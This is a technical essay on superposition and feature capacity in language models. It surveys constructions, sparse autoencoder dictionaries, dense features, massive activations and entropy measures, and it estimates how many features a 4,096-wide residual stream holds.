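The sparsity assumption is severe, because the basic construction allows only two active features. Allowing *k* active features multiplies the required size by a factor that includes 2^*k*, which is about 137 billion for the 37 active features in earlier examples. The lower limit also has a weakness, because it counts the same outputs in a different order as separate arrangements. If only the set of outputs matters, the limit becomes somewhat looser.

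Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network of width *d* can store and compute with roughly *d*² features, again ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 17 million features for a width of 4,096.

### Many small circuits in one network

Computing an AND takes one step, but much of what a network does probably takes several. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) ask how many separate multi-step computations fit into one network. They embed *T* small networks, or circuits, each with *c* neurons per layer, in a large network with *d* neurons per layer. At most *k* circuits are active on any input.

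One construction copies each neuron of a circuit onto several neurons of a large network and reads its value back by averaging the copies. Corresponding neurons from two circuits are laid out so that they never share more than one neuron of the large network, which limits how much any circuit can disturb another.

In the first layer, active circuits add a little noise to inactive ones. This ordinary interference has a size of about √(*kc*/*d*), which does not depend on *T*. In the second layer, the weights of all the inactive circuits act on this noise and send some of it back into the active circuits. The number of stored circuits now matters because, as in the lookup matrix, the weights of inactive circuits are still present.

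If every neuron let noise through, the error would grow by a factor of about √(*Tc*/*d*) per layer. That factor exceeds 1 whenever the circuits are in superposition, so the noise would soon swamp the signal. Linsefors and Bushnaq prevent this by assuming that inactive circuits ignore small disturbances. Their ReLUs then stay at zero, and noise can pass only through neurons that some active circuit is using. The typical error on active circuits after *l* layers is about

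√((*l* − 1)*kTc*²/*d*²),

which grows slowly with depth.

Even the worst errors stay small only if the number of small circuits, *T*, is below about *d*²/(*k*²*c*²), apart from logarithmic factors. The small circuits together have about *Tc*² weights per layer, so this limit prevents them from having more weights than the large network. The network can store values for far more circuits if it doesn't compute on them, about exp(*d*/(8*kc*))/*c*. For a width of *d* = 4,096 and *k* = 3 active circuits with *c* = 4 neurons per layer, the limit is about 8 × 10¹⁷ circuits for storage and at most 117,000 for computation.

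Even 117,000 is probably far too optimistic. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) reports a test of the theory with hand-written weights. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of four neurons each, or 2,228 circuit neurons in total. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector at every layer if a switch was on. When one circuit was active, all 557 gave better answers through the first two rotations than guessing the average would. When three were active, at least one circuit did no better than guessing the average on the first rotation.

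Once the noise became large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on others. In a discussion of these results, *Rotations in Superposition* reports that the theory worked when *Tc*²/*d*² was below 0.004. For this network, that means a limit of 250 circuits with 1,000 neurons between them, so there is no superposition. If the same threshold applied at a width of 4,096, the network could hold about 4,200 circuits, which together would have about four times as many neurons as each layer.

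The post suggests two reasons language models can still memorize so much. Many lookups are shallow, so errors have fewer layers in which to build up, and many are not independent. For example, a model that stores both the capital of France and the location of the Eiffel Tower can send both to one set of neurons for sentences that end in "Paris". Lucius Bushnaq adds that, in early results on the smallest GPT-2, the number of simple circuit pieces he finds rarely exceeds the number of neurons in a layer.

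### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The constructions so far use hand-chosen weights, so they show what is possible but not what training produces. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have an example from training. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons but had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, which ranged from −1 to 1 when active.

A network that handles 50 of the 100 inputs perfectly and ignores the other 50 has an average squared error of 0.083 per active input, because the error averages 1/6 for the ignored inputs and is zero for the rest. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, apparently by sharing neurons among them.

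Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. In the original design, a fixed random embedding mixed a little of every input into every target output. The network therefore had to reproduce this mixture as well as apply the ReLUs, and it beat the 0.083 baseline by reproducing the mixture well. Its advantage shrank when Bhagat and colleagues weakened the mixture and disappeared when they removed it. They also switched a network trained with the mixture to the task without it, and its error immediately rose to the baseline or above.

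A follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), removed the mixture and used the fourth power of the error in training instead of the square. The network then handled all 100 inputs about equally well with its 50 neurons. Ignoring an input causes large errors, which the fourth power penalises much more heavily than many small ones. Every exponent tested above 2 gave the same kind of solution, while with the square the network ignored half the inputs.

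The successful network encoded each input in five to seven neurons and read it back from almost the same neurons, much like the random sets in the constructions. To test this, the researchers moved the activity for one input onto another input's neurons and checked whether the network's output then corresponded to the second input.

Other experiments also suggest that the choice of loss matters. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* describes 400 small trained networks. With squared error, the interference in a linear readout was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum, while with the fourth power of the error it was within 0.02% of the minimum. Language models train on neither loss, so we can't tell from these results which solution they find.

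Training may also find solutions unlike those theorists have designed. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a separate paper, trained networks on Universal AND with each input on its own axis. The networks learned dense circuits with overlapping computations, even when they had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron.

### Bits per parameter

Several groups have measured how much information language models store in their weights, or parameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on made-up facts, each consisting of a subject, an attribute and a value, so they knew how much information each fact contained. For example, a value drawn from 1,024 equally likely options contains 10 bits. They found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, even with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store about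 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on sequences of uniformly random tokens. No part of such data helps predict the rest, so a model can do better than chance only by memorizing. For each model size, they used larger and larger datasets until the total amount memorized stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

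These figures depend on the task and on how well training works. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers that had to memorize random labels, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In each case, however, capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, as it does in the lookup matrix.

Bits per parameter limit how much arbitrary content a model can learn, but they do not directly measure how many features it has. One reason is that a fact is usually a link between features. With 10,000 subjects and 100 relations, there are a million possible facts but only 10,100 features for the subjects and relations. A model can learn many more facts without needing new directions.

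The number of bits a feature needs also varies widely. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. If each feature needed only a 20-bit link to another, the model could store 700 million features. If each needed its own pattern of 4,096 weights, with one bit per weight, it could store about 3.4 million. The random layer in Universal AND makes every pairwise AND readable without training, so those features use none of this capacity.

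## How many features does a real residual stream hold?

Nobody can count the features in a language model's residual stream directly, because nobody has a complete list of them. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. For each dictionary, we can measure how many directions it has, how many are active on a token, and how much of the vector they fail to explain. These numbers resemble the quantities in the earlier formulas, but the people who train the autoencoder choose some of them, and estimating a feature count from them takes several doubtful steps.

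### The largest dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model whose width the company has not published. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The rarer a concept was, the larger a dictionary had to be to contain an entry for it. Rare concepts therefore often had no entry, and they describe their set of features as incomplete.

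In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the entries in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were never active, leaving roughly 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million in use. Templeton and colleagues call the unused entries dead and expect better training to reduce their number. A few may just be rare, since a feature that is active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never being active in the sample.

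More recent releases have smaller dictionaries but cover many more layers and models. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, covering every layer of five Gemma 3 models. Its dictionaries have 16,000 to 1 million entries and were trained to have between 10 and 150 active at a time (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Alibaba's Qwen team released dictionaries for seven models with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and almost none of their entries are dead.

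In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested many public dictionaries on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. The table lists Anthropic's own figures for its largest dictionary first, followed by some of Delisle and Tan's results. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both have a width of 4,096.

| Dictionary | Entries | Active per token | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
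| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 34 million | under 300 | at most 35% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11% |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 32% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 33% |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 28% |

The Qwen team fixed the number of active entries at 50 or 100 per token by keeping only the largest readings, and the Gemma Scope 2 team trained towards a target number. A model may have more active features than its dictionary is allowed to use, so the number of active entries doesn't measure *k*, the number of active features.

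The unexplained variance suggests that the dictionaries are missing something, but adding entries reduces it only slowly. For the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a dictionary of 32,768 entries leaves 37% of the variance unexplained, and one four times as large leaves 32%. The unexplained share also varies with depth. On the prompts used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 entries left 6% unexplained at the first layer and 53% at a late one.

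Variance is also an imperfect guide to which features affect a model's predictions. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Qwen3 models, with about 80 or 160 entries active at a time. The larger number hardly changed the share of variance explained, but putting the reconstructions back into the model generally harmed its predictions less. Some features that add little to the length of the activation vector evidently affect what later layers compute.

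### Why is a dictionary's size not a feature count?

The person who trains an autoencoder chooses the size of its dictionary, so a dictionary with a million entries is not evidence of a million features. The entries in use are better evidence, but they also depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

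Unmatched entries can still have structure that reappears across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each entry was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Most of the ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable entries. Each unstable entry had little effect, and most responded to rare surface forms in the text. Yet groups of unstable entries covered much the same subspaces from run to run. This is possible because two runs can recover the same plane but represent it with different pairs of directions.

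Entries also split as dictionaries grow. A small dictionary may have one entry for a broad feature, while a larger one may have several for narrower versions of it. McDougall and colleagues hope their release will help to solve this problem, among others. On the outputs of attention layers, the 65,000-entry dictionaries of He and colleagues preserved the model's predictions less consistently than their 16,000-entry ones. They suggest splitting as one reason. Another possible reason is absorption, in which a specific entry takes over part of the activity of a more general one.

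Splitting makes it hard to say when a count is finished. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. They trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same small network, whose task had a known, limited structure. Their feature count levelled off when the penalty on activity was strong enough, but kept rising at every size they tried when the penalty was weak.

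Curved features could inflate the count even more. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle, which needs only two dimensions. The autoencoders reduced their loss by covering the circle with more and more entries, each active on a shorter arc, and could use dozens before the loss stopped falling. On hollow spheres in higher dimensions, they could use at least 10,000.

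This matters when an autoencoder can use an entry either to cover a common curved feature more finely or to represent a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues assume that the feature of rank *r* has an activity rate proportional to 1/*r*^(1+α), and that the loss on a curved feature with *n* entries falls as 1/*n*^β. If β is less than α, the best dictionary uses a larger share of its entries for common curved features as it grows. In their simulation of a case where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million entries covered only 3 million features.

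The circle in that experiment had a fixed radius, though, so the feature always had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, the loss stopped falling at about two entries per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this the strongest argument that curved features are not a serious problem in practice. Tiling would produce many entries with nearly the same direction, so they also looked for such entries in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 entries had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead. It is still unknown whether real dictionaries waste many entries on tiling.

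All these effects make a dictionary larger than the set of features it covers. But dictionaries can also undercount, because they lack entries for rare concepts and leave a quarter or more of the variance unexplained in many layers. Nobody knows the size of either error, so we cannot tell whether the true count is above or below the dictionary size, or by how much.

### Features that are active much of the time

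The earlier formulas assume that features are rarely active, but some dictionary entries are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether these dense entries come from the model or from the way autoencoders train. They removed the subspace of the dense entries from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, and a new autoencoder trained on what remained learned almost no dense entries. When they instead removed the subspace of an equally large set of ordinary entries, the new autoencoder learned dense entries again. The frequent activity is therefore a property of the residual stream.

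Many dense entries have recognisable functions. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, which is relevant to every prediction. Others track parts of speech, raise the probability of words that begin with a certain letter, or affect the model's confidence in its next prediction. A few seem to represent the current topic, so their meaning changes from text to text.

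Dense entries often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because an autoencoder's entries can only have positive strengths. The autoencoder therefore needs two entries to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Each pair represents a single line, which is one feature by the definition used here, so counting entries counts that feature twice.

A dense feature that is active on 30% of tokens adds as much to the average *k* as 3,000 rare features that are each active on one token in 10,000. Dense features are also poor candidates for sharing dimensions, because they would interfere with their neighbours so often. A model with 4,096 dimensions could give a few dozen dense features their own dimensions and still have almost all of the rest for other features to share.

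Training choices can hide dense signals, however. McDougall and colleagues penalized frequently active entries and eliminated every entry active more than 10% of the time. Given the experiment by Sun and colleagues, this probably changed how the dictionaries describe the dense signals without removing them from the model.

Michaud and colleagues also measured how activity rates fall from common dictionary entries to rare ones. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most common entry, rates fell with rank *r* as about 1/*r*^0.74 in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 entries and as 1/*r*^0.57 in one of 32,000. Both declines are slower than the 1/*r* pattern of word frequencies.

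If these curves held up to a million features, about three or four times as many would be active per token as in those dictionaries. The number of features a cut-off could read would grow no faster than roughly the width raised to a power between 2.3 and 3.8, which is fast but not exponential. But splitting and tiling change the rates of dictionary entries, so the curve for real features could be steeper or shallower.

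The same slopes are relevant to tiling. Michaud and colleagues think they suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But if rates are proportional to 1/*r*^(1+α), slopes of 0.74 and 0.57 imply a negative α. That would put α below β, and larger dictionaries would mainly add new features.

### How evenly does the stream use its dimensions?

If activations varied equally in all 4,096 directions, each direction would hold 0.024% of the variance. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction holds between 70% and 99.9%. Massive activations cause this concentration. They are extremely large values that early layers write at a few token positions, often the first, and they draw attention to those positions.

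Training produces this concentration, which varies with depth. In Pythia-160M, the largest direction accounts for 5% of the variance at the embeddings, more than 90% in layers 3 to 7, and 6% after the final rescaling. In untrained copies of the same model, it accounts for about 4% or 5% at every layer.

In some models, nearly all of the effect comes from the first token of each text. Leaving out that token lowers the share of the largest direction from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but in Qwen2.5-7B the share remains at 99.7%. In layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations lowers the share from 99% to 2.5%, which is still about 100 times what it would be if all directions had equal shares.

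When one direction holds most of the variance, the share of variance a dictionary explains can overstate how good the dictionary is. In Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the largest direction unexplained. Excluding the largest direction raises the unexplained variance for Gemma 3 1B from the 11% in the table above to 25%. The figures for Llama and Qwen3 barely change, because they already exclude the tokens that cause the dominant direction.

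The largest direction also affects the count of entries. Each dictionary used 38 to 106 entries to jointly rebuild it, and these entries hardly ever recurred in another run. In five of the models, these entries made the 50 entries with the most effect on predictions less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. When Delisle and Tan removed the largest direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 matched across runs in the affected models. However, only 44% to 68% of entries matched across whole dictionaries, so massive activations do not explain most of the disagreement between runs.

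A single dominant direction reduces storage capacity only slightly, because other features can still use the 4,095 dimensions at right angles to it. An uneven spread over those remaining dimensions would matter much more. If the features were effectively confined to 1,000 dimensions, the limit for a million features would fall from 37 active at a time to 9.

### Counting features by entropy

Bereska and colleagues avoid treating every entry equally by weighting each one by how much the model uses it. They add up an entry's strength over many tokens and divide by the total for all entries, which gives its share *p*ᵢ. The effective number of features is then

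*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Four entries with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, *F* is about 2.6.

They first checked the measure on toy networks with 20 features in five dimensions, where it correlated at 0.94 with a count taken from the weights. They then applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model with a width of 512. In one of its feedforward layers, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active at some point, and the effective number of features was 5,600. A figure in the same paper shows a peak of about 10,000 for that layer, and both numbers are far larger than the layer's number of dimensions.

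The measure is less useful for finding *N*. Bereska and colleagues note that a network with 1,000 interpretable features could have an effective number of only 50 if most of them are rare, and rare features are the ones that superposition can store in large numbers. The measure's absolute value also depends on the size of the dictionary and how the autoencoder was trained, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks measured in the same way.

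### An estimate for a width of 4,096

The table applies the limits derived in earlier sections to a model with a width of 4,096 and 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B. The inputs are rough values from the measurements above.

| Basis of the estimate | Features | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Packing, overlaps up to 0.1 | 28,000 | random directions; a guaranteed minimum |
| Packing, overlaps up to 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | the same |
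| Reading, 35 active | 2.3 million | equal strengths, random directions, cut-off at one half, almost no errors |
| Reading, 50 active | 28,000 | the same |
| Reading, 100 active | 167 | the same |
| Computing over many layers | 262,000 | *d*^1.5, with error correction, ignoring logarithms |
| Computing, upper estimate | 17 million | *d*², ignoring logarithms |
| Parameters, 4,096 bits per feature | 3.9 million | 2 bits per parameter |
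| Parameters, 20 bits per feature | 800 million | the same |

The packing rows are minimums, so neither one caps the number of features.

The reading rows are very sensitive to *k*, the number of active features. Values of 35, 50 and 100 all come from public dictionaries for models of this width, and the resulting limits range from 2.3 million features to fewer features than the model's 4,096 axes. A better cut-off sharply raises the limit at *k* = 50, to about 310 million features, but at *k* = 100 it allows only about 290 features.

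These rows also ignore the part of the activation vector that the dictionary doesn't explain, which interferes with readings no matter what it consists of. In the Llama dictionary, 35 active entries explain 68% of the variance. If those entries are equally strong, the whole vector causes as much interference as about 51 of them would. The limit then drops from 2.3 million features to about 21,000.

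The computing rows depend only on the width, so they do not change with *k* as long as few features are active. They are still rough, because *d*² treats each layer as a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, while a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers, like Qwen3-8B, has about 13 times as many parameters per layer. In the discussion on the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the same quadratic rule gives about 67 million features for a width of 8,192. If Claude 3 Sonnet has that width, which is a guess, a dictionary of 34 million entries would be reasonable for it.

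The parameter rows cover the whole model. If its 36 layers shared no features, the range for one layer would be about 110,000 to 22 million.

The next table gives the expected number of false readings per token for different values of *k* and *N*, assuming random directions, equal strengths and a cut-off at one half.

| Active features *k* | 65,536 stored | 1 million stored | 17 million stored |
|---|---|---|---|
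| 35 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 3 | 50 |
| 100 | 45 | 690 | 11,500 |
| 300 | 2,100 | 32,000 | 540,000 |

Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 does nearly as much damage as storing 256 times as many features. A good measurement of how many features are active, and how strongly, would therefore narrow the estimate more than a larger dictionary would.

A cautious range for this width is tens of thousands to tens of millions of features. The low end comes from Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, in which 30% of the entries recurred. That is about 39,000 entries, nearly ten times the width of Llama 3 8B. This only suggests a minimum, because the entries describe a feedforward network rather than the stream, and some may be fragments of the same feature. The high end comes from the computing and parameter limits and assumes that the model uses its features.

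### One hundred active features among a million

The entry for 100 active features and a million stored ones seems to conflict with the idea that models store millions of features. Applying a cut-off would wrongly mark about 690 absent features as present, along with the 100 real ones. Some of the assumptions behind that number must be wrong for language models.

The most doubtful assumption is that all features are equally strong. In layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the dictionary with 50 active entries explains 67% of the variance, and the one with 100 explains 72%. If all features were equally strong, doubling the number of active ones should have added much more than five percentage points. If we treat the second dictionary as the first with 50 more active entries, the added entries would have, on average, about 28% of the strength of the original 50.

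Fifty features at strength 1 and fifty at 0.28 cause as much interference as 54 at full strength. A cut-off at one half then produces about 7 false readings among a million features, instead of 690. Counting the unexplained 28% of the variance as interference raises that to about 100. The cut-off also misses nearly all of the weaker features, so either they don't matter to later layers or they reach those layers by another route.

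False readings may also do less harm than one would expect from their number, because interference usually pushes them only slightly past the cut-off. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5, whose output is then doubled, gives about 1 for a real feature and on average only 0.08 for a false one. If a layer wrote all these outputs back along random directions, the squared length of the 690 false contributions would be about 9, compared with about 100 for the real features. With a JumpReLU, which passes on the full reading, the false contributions would have a squared length of about 200 and would outweigh the real ones.

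No layer reads a million features. With four neurons per dimension, a layer has 16,384 neurons and can make about that many one-step readings. With 100 equally strong features active, about 11 of those readings would be false. If the layer read a random selection of features, fewer than two of them would be active, so false readings would still outnumber correct ones. Reading fewer features therefore helps only if the layer mostly reads common features or combines several readings before acting on them.

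A model might also discard readings that do not fit the topic of a text, or subtract strong features before it reads weaker ones, but no one has shown that language models rely on either method at this scale. The false-reading estimate therefore rules out a million features only if the model stores them in random directions, has 100 active at equal strength, and reads them nearly perfectly in one step.

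### What can a packing argument establish?

By the random packing formula, 34 million directions fit into 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 0.13. The number of entries alone is therefore no reason to doubt that a dictionary of 34 million entries represents that many different features in a stream with a few thousand dimensions.

The Welch bound leaves little room for superposition at this width if overlaps must stay below about 0.016. To apply this limit to a real model, we would need evidence that its layers require overlaps that small.

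We cannot infer how many features a model stores from the number of available directions, because training may leave most of those directions unused. That number also does not predict how many features a wider model would gain, since the measured activity rates of dictionary entries and the limits on computation both suggest that the number of features grows as a power of the width.

The packing count is not a reliable maximum either, because features that never occur together can overlap far more than the chosen tolerance allows. Finding more directions in a stream than the count permits would show that some of them overlap more than the tolerance, but not whether that overlap does any harm.
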